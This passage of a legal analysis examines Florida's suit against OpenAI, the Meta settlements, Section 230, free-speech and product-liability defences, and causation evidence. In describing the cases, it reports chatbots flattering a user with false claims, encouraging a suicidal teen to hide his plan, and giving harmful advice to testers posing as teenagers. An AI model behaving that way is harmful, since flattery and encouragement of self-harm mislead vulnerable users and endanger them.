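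The first jury's total could reflect as few as 75,000 violations, while the second jury found almost 44 million under the same law. Given that range, a company can hardly predict what it risks by going to trial. This uncertainty gives a state great bargaining power, but it also gives the company a reasonable complaint to raise on appeal.

### Meta settles with 48 states

The coalition's federal case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company had consistently put profit before safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to testify in Meta's defence when the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, though Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she first questioned the lawyers about the details.

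Meta will pay 47 states, Washington, DC, and three territories between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas apparently has a separate award, which would explain why Meta itself put the total at $18 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- They may spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and the apps stop working for them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions.
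- They get no notifications at night or during school hours.
- They no longer see how many likes a post has, or filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a feed that doesn't use their personal data to select posts.

Meta must also check users' ages more reliably, accept an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about safety. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap", which is an exaggeration if parents can remove it.

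According to Ortutay and Chan, Meta will release about $5 billion of its payment only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and together pay the same amount. Without those restrictions, a teenager who had used up two hours on Instagram could switch to TikTok. If both competitors comply, Meta's own limit falls to one hour. The tobacco companies similarly worried about losing customers to cheap cigarettes, and they too used their settlement to get the states' help against rivals.

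But the tobacco payments rose with cigarette sales, while Meta's payments don't rise with the hours teenagers spend on its apps, so they give Meta no reason to make the apps less absorbing. Any improvement will have to come from the new restrictions or from how the states use the money.

Some of those restrictions also have drawbacks. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the age checks will intrude on every user's privacy, and that the settlement limits all children "regardless of their individual needs". Some teenagers, such as lonely ones in small towns, may have good reasons to be online at midnight.

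William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said Meta had "essentially surrendered at trial", according to MLex (2026). He may be right, but companies also settle cases they expect to win. Meta told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely, if not impossible, but even a 1% chance of losing that much would be worth paying $14 billion to avoid. The settlement is good evidence that the states had bargaining power, but weaker evidence that Meta's features caused a mental health crisis.

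### Few cases reach a jury

Families have had more settlements than verdicts. The next two teenagers whose cases the Los Angeles court picked for trial either settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). No jury has yet decided a school district's claim, which is the closest thing in this litigation to a Medicaid claim.

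Jury selection in a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. The plaintiffs were two girls who said they had been on YouTube since the age of three. YouTube and TikTok had already settled with both, and Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other on 30 October. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, Daily Maverick's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports. Because every defendant settled before a verdict, the bellwether trial didn't show what other cases are worth, and lawyers on both sides still have little besides Kaley's $6 million to base an estimate on.

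### Florida refuses the money

Florida was the only state without a settlement or a verdict against Meta by the end of August. Uthmeier called the payouts "peanuts" and said, "We'll see them at trial," according to Insurance Journal's *Florida AG Rejects Meta Settlement but Takes $1.2M From Deloitte Over DEI* (2026). WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share* reports his complaint that the whole settlement amounted to about a month of Meta's revenue. Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, so his arithmetic is right, but the company will pay over ten years.

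New Mexico's results make Uthmeier's decision look less reckless. Its $942 million comes to more than $400 per resident, while Minnesota will get between $37 and $53 per resident. The gap is even wider on privacy. Minnesota accepted $8.5 million to end claims over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained Facebook users' data, while New Mexico won $25 billion in a case that grew partly out of the same scandal. But New Mexico could lose everything on appeal, while Minnesota can count on its minimum payment. Florida has no payment or judgment, and no trial date was known when Uthmeier turned the deal down.

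Uthmeier has since used the strategy against TikTok. Two weeks after suing OpenAI, he sued TikTok for deceiving parents about the app's safety, according to the Florida Attorney General's *AG James Uthmeier Launches Lawsuit Against TikTok for Deceiving Parents* (2026).

### What an appeal could undo

Meta filed its appeal in Kaley's case in July 2026, and YouTube said it would appeal too. Their best argument is the one Kuhl rejected, that a claim about endless scroll is really a claim about posts. If a higher court agreed, it would overturn the verdict, and thousands of other suits would lose their main theory. A court could instead accept the distinction between design and content but order a new trial because the jury had heard too much about content.

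The higher courts have mostly avoided the question. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok because they came too early, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The companies can raise Section 230 again after a final judgment. In May the US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's challenge to Vermont's suit, but that dispute was about whether Vermont's courts had power over the company. Plaintiffs have presented both decisions as victories. In practice they were, because the cases could continue, but neither decision approved the design theory.

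New Mexico's $375 million penalty looks less likely to be overturned than Kaley's award because it rests largely on Meta's own public statements, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Meta could still challenge how the jury counted violations. The nuisance order is more vulnerable because it concerns how the platforms operate and relies on a broad reading of an old doctrine. The multistate settlement is the safest because Meta agreed to it, and winning the Los Angeles appeal wouldn't by itself release the company from its promises.

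Florida's case against OpenAI includes both kinds of claim. The count about what OpenAI told parents resembles the New Mexico case, so it could survive even if Meta wins in California. A Meta victory could hurt the design-defect count more, especially if the ruling rests on the First Amendment, which protects far more than other people's posts.

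## Whether a chatbot is a product or its answers are protected speech

Cigarettes harm people through smoke, so the tobacco cases raised free speech questions only about advertising, and the companies promised in their settlement with Florida not to pursue those. ChatGPT's alleged harms come through words, so OpenAI can argue that product liability law doesn't cover a chatbot, that Section 230 shields the company, and that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. The first argument would defeat only Florida's two strict liability counts, but the other two could defeat much more of the case.

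### Software as a product

Strict liability applies only to a "product", a word that the rule Florida's courts follow doesn't define. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in the case against Character.AI, written by Judge Anne Conway, reviews the law. The rule comes from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. A later edition adds that other things, such as electricity, can count if people buy and use them in much the same way as physical goods. Software might qualify on that reasoning, but judges have hesitated when its purpose is to convey ideas.

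Their hesitation comes from cases about books and games. In 1988 two people ate wild mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. The judges reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. Tone gives the example of a book whose binding explodes. The injured reader would have a product liability claim because the object caused the injury, rather than its ideas. Another appeals court used similar reasoning to reject a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had led her son to suicide.

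Apps are harder to classify. In 2022 a Florida trial judge allowed a product claim against the ride company Lyft by a person one of its drivers had hit. The plaintiff said the app had distracted the driver, and the judge ruled that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in it and not any idea it contained. A California judge decided in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, but didn't consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. The federal judge in charge of the social media cases examined the platforms' functions one by one and found that some were more like "tangible personal property" than like ideas (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

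A chatbot's features are hard to sort this way because many of them consist of words. The three dots that Character.AI displays, as if a character were typing, are part of the app, but the humanlike "Uhm" its characters write is part of the answer. Sycophancy raises the same problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI may have produced it through a design decision, but users encounter it only as sentences that agree with them.

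In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about sycophancy, which is a feature of the chatbot's answers, but less convincing about a sign-up page that doesn't check a child's age, since a court can assess that page without reading any answers.

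Congress could settle the product question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. OpenAI could still raise a First Amendment defense, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

### Section 230 and "another" author

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The word "another" limits this protection to information that someone else provides. The law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a company that helps create a harmful text can't use Section 230 to avoid liability for it.

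ChatGPT may write a sentence that nobody has written before. When it told Allan Brooks that he was close to a historic mathematical discovery, it generated that claim rather than repeating someone else's opinion of his work.

An AI summary of other people's pages can add accusations that those pages don't make. In 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop falsely linking two publishers to scams in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt's *liability*, the accusations didn't appear in any of the sources that Google linked, and the court classified the summaries as Google's own content. The case was decided under German law, which doesn't determine what Section 230 means.

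OpenAI's best reply is that ChatGPT is a neutral tool for processing information from other people. American courts have often asked whether a company contributed to the part of a text that makes it unlawful, and they have protected search engines that show extracts from other websites. If a user asks ChatGPT to summarize a web page that libels a neighbour, and the summary is accurate, the libel came from a page the user chose. OpenAI could extend this argument to any answer by pointing out that other people wrote most of the model's training text and that the user's prompt determines the output.

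That extension probably goes too far. A novelist also learns from other people's books and may follow a customer's instructions, but is still the author of the novel. The argument works best for quotations and close summaries, and it gets weaker as the model adds more of its own material.

OpenAI would also have trouble combining this defence with a free speech claim, because it would be arguing both that the answers are its own expression and that somebody else provided them. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since lawyers may argue in the alternative and a newspaper can have rights in letters it didn't write. Still, Goldman suggests that Character.AI's lawyers may have emphasized its users' rights partly to avoid taking a position on whether the company was a publisher.

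As of early December, no known ruling had applied Section 230 to ChatGPT's answers, and Conway didn't decide the question for Character.AI. Recent social media decisions suggest that the law's protection is weakening anyway. In February a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 didn't block the state's claims over algorithms that keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

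In August the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's and TikTok's early appeals because it considered Section 230 a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *section 230* that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed at the start. He has a point, because a company that wins only after years of discovery has still paid for that discovery. The ruling doesn't bind Florida's courts, but if they agreed with it, OpenAI might have to give Uthmeier its internal documents before an appeals court considered the defence.

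### Whose free speech?

The First Amendment applies to lawsuits because a court uses state power when it orders someone to pay damages for speech. The Supreme Court relied on that principle in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned a $500,000 award against the newspaper. In Florida's case, the state is also the plaintiff. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are themselves speech, that they express choices the company made when it built the model, or that users have a right to receive them.

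The Supreme Court came closest to these questions in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, and trade groups sued. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company makes an expressive choice when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

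The majority did not address feeds that simply give users whatever their behaviour suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has chosen to exclude anything if a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful.

ChatGPT resembles both kinds of feed. OpenAI writes rules about what the chatbot should refuse to discuss, and its trainers reward answers that follow them, which looks like editing. The company also trains the model on what pleases people, which looks more like the feeds the Court set aside. The editing argument is least useful for the answers that matter most in Florida's complaint, because OpenAI could hardly tell a jury that encouraging a teenager to kill himself was a message it had chosen to send.

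OpenAI is therefore safer relying on its users' right to receive information. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* points out that users' access to a chatbot's output is also at stake. An adult who asks about a medicine's side effects has an interest in the answer whether a pharmacist or a program wrote it. Goldman, who is otherwise sympathetic to the companies, is uncomfortable celebrating this right when the recipient was allegedly addicted to the content and used it for self-harm. The argument is more persuasive on behalf of ChatGPT's many other users.

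Even if the answers are speech, the First Amendment won't always protect them, since it allows defamation suits, for example. In July 2026 Google lost a bid to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A defamation claim depends on treating the output as a statement, so Starbuck doesn't need to call the AI a defective product.

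The First Amendment also doesn't protect speech that is integral to a crime, an exception that might cover a chatbot coaching someone through a robbery. Tone doubts that this exception will often apply to AI developers, who usually don't know what an individual user is planning.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with Character.AI chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters, according to a lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after he asked one of the chatbots what it would think if he could "come home right now" and it encouraged him to come.

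Character.AI's lawyers argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, as it had barred suits over songs and games. "The medium makes no difference," they wrote, according to Courthouse News. On 21 May 2025, Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

Conway first ruled that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights. She compared it to a beer seller the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of young men barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". She said the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, and she wanted them to explain how it was similar to those media.

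On product liability, Conway drew the same line as the judge in the Lyft case. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about faults in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it contained. The alleged defects she mentioned included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She also let the claims for negligence, failure to warn and violations of FDUTPA continue, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had deliberately caused emotional distress.

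Conway therefore did not decide that a chatbot's answers fall outside the First Amendment, or that a language model is a product in every respect. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by some of Garcia's lawyers, called the decision "truly historic" and described the central issue as whether the model itself was defective. Conway's ruling was more cautious because it separated the app from the ideas the model conveyed.

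Conway's treatment of speech is the part of her ruling most likely to fail in other courts. Goldman thinks it is obvious that words strung together are speech, regardless of who produced them. Conway relied heavily on Barrett's question, but Barrett was asking whether deleting posts by machine is expressive, and nobody doubted that the posts themselves were. Conway also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment refers to "speech" and not to speakers, which makes the lack of a human author less important. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue, and Character.AI consists almost entirely of such devices.

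Another judge could well hold that a chatbot's output is usually speech and still let a case like Garcia's continue, because not all the claims about the app's design depend on whether its output is speech. Critics worry about the opposite ruling. AEI, a free-market think tank, warned that if Conway later found that the output wasn't speech and other courts followed her, developers would be less willing to build such tools.

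### Why the ruling doesn't bind Florida's judges

A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character.AI and Google needed permission, which judges normally give only if an appeal could settle an important legal question and bring the case closer to an end. Several outsiders supported their request, including FIRE. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued for an immediate appeal, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes Judge Conway's First Amendment analysis as "cursory".

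Conway rejected four requests to file outside briefs, finding them unhelpful for deciding whether to allow an appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later she refused to allow the appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she refused because the case would go forward even if the companies won the appeal.

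WUFT (2025) reported that Lyrissa Lidsky, a law professor at the University of Florida, had called the case a potential test of broader questions about AI. The case never became that test because the parties settled in January 2026. Columbia Journalism Review notes that the trial was due in November and that Character.AI admitted no liability.

The judge in Highlands County is free to disagree with Conway, a federal trial judge whose decisions don't bind other judges, federal or state. Florida's supreme court has the final word on the meaning of "product", and Conway could only predict what it would decide. The Lyft decision she relied on came from another trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges either. Florida's judges have to follow the US Supreme Court and Florida's appeals courts on the First Amendment, but there was no sign by early December that any of those courts had ruled on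 whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

Uthmeier's lawyers can still use Conway's reasoning. She applied Florida law, including FDUTPA, to a Florida teenager's use of a chatbot, and no other decision is as close to their case.

### The widow's suit over the Florida State shooting

Later rulings on chatbots have added little. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit alleging that ChatGPT influenced a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he was deciding whether the case should wait for similar ones in state court. He didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or its answers are speech.

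*Joshi v. OpenAI* could produce the next important decision in Florida. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the Florida State shooting, sued in federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. According to the summary of her complaint in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), she argues that ChatGPT is a product because of its features and its availability to the public, and adds that OpenAI itself calls it one. OpenAI's use of the word is weak evidence, because banks also call mortgages products.

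Joshi's lawyers also tried to answer the Section 230 defence before OpenAI had raised it. They argue that ChatGPT reasons and communicates with its users rather than passively storing other people's information. This argument is sound for text that the model composes. Their claim that OpenAI created ChatGPT's training data is much more doubtful, because other people wrote most of it.

One of Joshi's main complaints is that ChatGPT had no proper way to refer a dangerous conversation to a human. This complaint helps avoid a First Amendment objection because OpenAI could add such a system without banning any answer. However, the system would have to react to what users write, so it wouldn't be entirely separate from speech. Joshi also objects to particular answers, including one about when the campus would be busiest, which ChatGPT could also give to a student who wanted to hand out leaflets.

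OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the case. The company argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October Joshi responded that OpenAI can't hide behind the First Amendment, Law360 reported. No decision was known by early December.

Tone describes a recent case against Netflix that OpenAI can cite. A family blamed the series *13 Reasons Why* for a girl's suicide, and tried to avoid the free speech problem by suing over the algorithm that recommended it to vulnerable children. The court dismissed the case because "without the content, there would be no claim." Joshi could respond that Netflix recommended a drama it showed to everyone, while ChatGPT wrote its answers for one man in response to his questions.

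### A missing age check and a harmful sentence

Suppose a 12-year-old girl opens a ChatGPT account with a false date of birth. Weeks later, ChatGPT suggests ways to hide from her parents that she has stopped eating, and she becomes seriously ill. Her parents could sue OpenAI for not checking her age, or for what ChatGPT told her.

The age claim looks like the one against Lyft. It concerns the app, and a court can judge the sign-up process without deciding which ideas are harmful. Section 230 doesn't bar the claim, because the parents aren't blaming OpenAI for anything another person posted.

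The First Amendment could still be an obstacle for Florida. States can ban the sale of cigarettes to children, but in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games. Goldman argued in his comments on *Garcia* that the government could never make online services check ages, so an app without age checks couldn't be defective. The Court has since rejected that absolute rule by upholding, in June 2025, a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. But OpenAI can point out that most of what ChatGPT writes is lawful for children to read.

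The claim about the sentence is closer to the mushroom case. The parents would argue that the words were defective, and the court would have to decide what a chatbot may write about food. A similar sentence might help a nurse or a worried father recognize an eating disorder. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect OpenAI, because its own model wrote the advice. The company would therefore rely mainly on the First Amendment.

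The girl's age would also help her parents here. Tone cites a 1959 Pennsylvania decision that a man wasn't liable for taunting a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The judges stressed that the visitor was an adult in full possession of his faculties. That reasoning doesn't fit a sick child getting advice from a chatbot in private.

In practice, a lawyer would bring both claims and argue that the girl would never have read the sentence if OpenAI had checked her age. Conway accepted this kind of argument when she wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that could turn any complaint about an answer into a complaint about design, since a chatbot can't write anything unless somebody has designed it to write. A better test would be whether the plaintiff can describe the missing safeguard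 without saying which ideas the chatbot must avoid. By that test, Florida's ten counts differ considerably:

| Florida's counts | What the state mainly objects to | Risk from the speech defences |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices; fraud | OpenAI's own statements about safety | Low for the advertising, higher for ChatGPT's human manner |
| Children's privacy | Collecting children's data without parental consent | Low |
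| Unconscionable practices | Terms of use and missing safeguards | Low for the terms |
| Unfair practices; negligence; gross negligence | Poor age checks and testing, but also harmful answers | Varies with the allegation |
| Failure to warn | Silence about dangers, including harmful answers | Moderate, and ChatGPT must be a product |
| Design defect | Flattery, human manner and harmful suggestions | High, and ChatGPT must be a product |
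| Public nuisance | The combined effect of all this on the public | High where it depends on answers |

Florida can win the negligence counts without proving that ChatGPT is a product, which the strict liability counts require. The state's allegation that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only one week is about the company's conduct. But Florida would have to explain what more testing would have prevented, and its examples are mostly things that ChatGPT wrote.

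The deception count raises a similar problem. Conway let Garcia sue under FDUTPA over characters that insisted they were real people. Goldman objects that those statements were part of the chatbot's content, not marketing. The same objection could be raised against Florida's claim that ChatGPT falsely seems human, but not against its claim about the promise to parents, because OpenAI's staff published that promise on a web page.

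A failure-to-warn claim falls somewhere in between. Courts usually let governments require a company to state plain facts about what it sells, as on a cigarette packet, and a warning doesn't limit the subjects a chatbot can discuss. But the family that sued Netflix also complained of a missing warning, and their case still failed.

Florida has the most room to strengthen its design-defect count, where it could focus on features such as memory that is on by default or the lack of a working link to a child's parents. The state also alleges that ChatGPT may "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence." A jury would find that behavior easier to condemn, but OpenAI could then argue that the state wants a judge to edit the chatbot's answers.

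## Whether Florida can prove that ChatGPT caused the harm

Even if a judge treats ChatGPT as a product and rejects the free speech defence, Florida must still prove for most of its claims that the chatbot caused injuries. Lawyers divide that task into general causation, showing that a product can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, showing that it harmed a particular person. The evidence that cigarettes can cause lung cancer was so strong that it nearly settled specific causation for smokers with the disease. Florida has some powerful evidence about individuals, but very little about ChatGPT's users as a group.

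### What the smoking research could prove

Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer as people who don't smoke, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Scientists established this without assigning anyone to smoke. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, for example, sent a questionnaire to British doctors in 1951 and followed more than 34,000 of the men for decades. Heavier smokers died of lung cancer more often, and smokers who quit reduced their risk.

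The tobacco companies objected that something else, such as a gene, might make people both smoke and get cancer. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the risk of cancer, a hidden factor could explain all of it only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody found such a factor. The same argument is much weaker for a small effect. If heavy chatbot users were 1.2 times as likely to become depressed, a factor only 1.2 times as common among them could be responsible, and insomnia or a recent divorce might easily be that much more common.

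A large increase in risk also helps to prove individual cases. If smokers have 20 times the normal risk of lung cancer, then 19 of every 20 smokers with the disease wouldn't have got it without smoking, so the chance that smoking caused a given smoker's cancer is 95%. States could apply such percentages to their medical bills, which Florida's 1994 law (since repealed) expressly allowed.

### Why a list of deaths isn't enough

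Florida describes more than a dozen people who died, attacked someone or broke down after talking to ChatGPT. But when millions of people use a product, some of them will do these things whether or not the product has any influence. Suppose five million Floridians use ChatGPT and their suicide rate matches the national one, about 14 per 100,000 a year. Then 700 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised everybody's risk, the numbers would change like this:

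| Increase in risk | Suicides a year among users | Suicides caused by ChatGPT | Chance that it caused any one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 735 | 35 | 5% |
| 50% | 1,050 | 350 | 33% |
| 100% | 1,400 | 700 | 50% |

On statistics alone, Florida could show that ChatGPT probably caused a given death only if using ChatGPT more than doubled the risk of suicide. A 5% increase in risk would still mean 35 more deaths a year, but researchers could hardly detect it, because Florida has roughly 3,500 suicides a year and chance alone commonly moves that number up or down by about 60.

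An average can also hide opposite effects. ChatGPT might greatly endanger a few people who spend weeks in delusional conversations and slightly help many others, whereas cigarettes are bad for practically everyone who smokes them.

A transcript can sometimes prove specific causation without statistics, which helps Florida. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Her boyfriend had begun a suicide attempt and abandoned it, and she told him to go back. Prosecutors didn't need a study of how often such pressure leads to suicide, because they could show that she had persuaded him to resume the attempt.

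The Florida Attorney General's Office describes a similar moment in Adam Raine's conversations. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the complete log confirms this, the exchange is better evidence of causation than any study Florida cites.

In November 2025, OpenAI told the California court hearing the Raine family's suit that Adam Raine had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. A death can have several legal causes, so his earlier illness doesn't excuse the company if ChatGPT made it worse. But the illness does make it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT.

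### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The most substantial experiment in Florida's complaint comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The study randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, so later differences probably come from the type of chat or the topic.

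The differences were tiny. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used the voices ended 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 than those who used text. Adjusting for time could have biased this result, because the mode itself affected how much time people spent. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

Florida cites a different result, that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and became more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so this is a correlation. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which weakens the objection that people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. But someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier,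 even if the chatbot did nothing to cause the loneliness.

Florida reports the correlation accurately, but says it "corroborates" research on teenage addiction. The participants' average age was 40. Florida also leaves out that loneliness fell slightly across the study as a whole. The season might explain that drop, and every participant used a chatbot, so neither OpenAI nor Florida can use the study to show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it.

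The experiment by Fang and colleagues complicates Florida's claim that a human-like manner is a design defect. The expressive voice led to less emotional dependence than text, and among heavy users the neutral voice was linked to less contact with other people. They conclude that a more human-like design doesn't necessarily lead to worse outcomes. OpenAI will surely cite this conclusion, but all the versions talked like a person to some degree, so the experiment provides little evidence about a chatbot that never pretended to be a friend.

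OpenAI also can't use the study to rule out severe harm. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Florida says that one man who killed his wife had been talking to ChatGPT for several hours a day.

### Fifty-four people and their essays

Florida's claim that ChatGPT causes "cognitive decline" relies heavily on *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, while sensors on their heads recorded electrical activity in their brains. *PAUSE* (2026), an article about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, summarizes the results. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain move together. They also felt the least ownership of their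 essays and remembered them poorly.

Florida adds that 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't remember a passage they had just written. That is 15 of the 18 people in the group. The result is unsurprising, since people remember little of a text that something else wrote for them. Putting less mental effort into a task doesn't show that someone's mental abilities have declined.

To prove a decline, the researchers would have to show that ChatGPT users later did worse on their own. They tested this in a final session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and seemed less engaged. But only 18 of the 54 participants took part, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the findings could support a more conservative interpretation.

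Florida interprets Kosmyna's study much less cautiously. Its lawyers present the study as a discovery about "cognitive atrophy", which the experiment didn't measure, and say that brain activity "almost halved". They then allege that ChatGPT causes cognitive decline in Florida's teenagers, although the participants were adults from universities around Boston. Kosmyna's team had asked journalists not to use words such as "harm" and "damage" to describe its results.

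The complaint treats a survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft the same way. Florida says the researchers found that excessive AI use "leads to" weaker judgment, but the sentence it quotes says only that AI "can potentially lead to" overreliance. The survey asked office workers about their own habits, so it couldn't have established much more.

*PAUSE*, a 2026 paper, provides better evidence about learning. It analyzes 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Because the data include the years before the release, they allow a before-and-after comparison that Florida's lists of victims do not.

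This harm is real and probably affects many more people than the tragedies do. But students learn less because they skip the work, and they would also learn less if they copied from a friend. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 science and technology students, raises the possibility of a cycle in which relying on AI weakens students' skills and weaker skills make them rely on it even more.

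### Researchers who posed as teenagers

Florida also cites tests in which adults pretended to be troubled teenagers. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark, posing as fictional teenagers, proposed six bad ideas to ten chatbots, such as dropping out of school. Florida says the chatbots supported one idea, staying in a bedroom for a month without human contact, "90% of the time". He proposed it to each chatbot once, so nine of the ten supported it.

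The chatbots Clark tested supported the proposals in 19 of 60 cases. Florida gives the results for the four proposals that some chatbots supported and omits the two that none did. It also doesn't say how ChatGPT answered.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested only ChatGPT. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds, asked about subjects such as drugs and self-harm, and classed 53% of 1,200 answers as harmful. Florida says a "typical conversation" consisted of a brief warning followed by a detailed, dangerous plan. That may fairly describe the answers classed as harmful, but the researchers chose their questions to provoke bad answers, so it doesn't describe a typical teenager's conversation.

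These tests are useful evidence that ChatGPT's design was dangerous in 2025, but weak evidence of how many teenagers it harmed. Similarly, a crash test can show that a car's fuel tank catches fire without anyone being hurt, but it can't show how many drivers will crash. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved, which matters more for an injunction than for damages.

Other research in the complaint involves real teenagers but has no comparison group. In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 15% of teenagers who used chatbots said that one had encouraged them to take risks or harm themselves. That figure covers chatbots in general and depends on what each teenager counted as encouragement. Drexel University researchers found all six signs of behavioural addiction in teenagers' Reddit posts, but they had chosen posts about relying too much on companion chatbots, so they were studying the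 people most likely to show those signs. Florida presents their findings as evidence about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT".

### More than a million people in crisis

OpenAI's published figures on its users look much worse than anything in the complaint. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which puts about 1.2 million people a week in the first group and 560,000 in the second, though the groups may overlap.

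It would be a mistake to call these people ChatGPT's victims, because many were presumably in crisis before they opened the app, just as most people who phone a crisis line were suicidal before they called. About one American adult in a hundred makes a suicide plan in any year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among its users.

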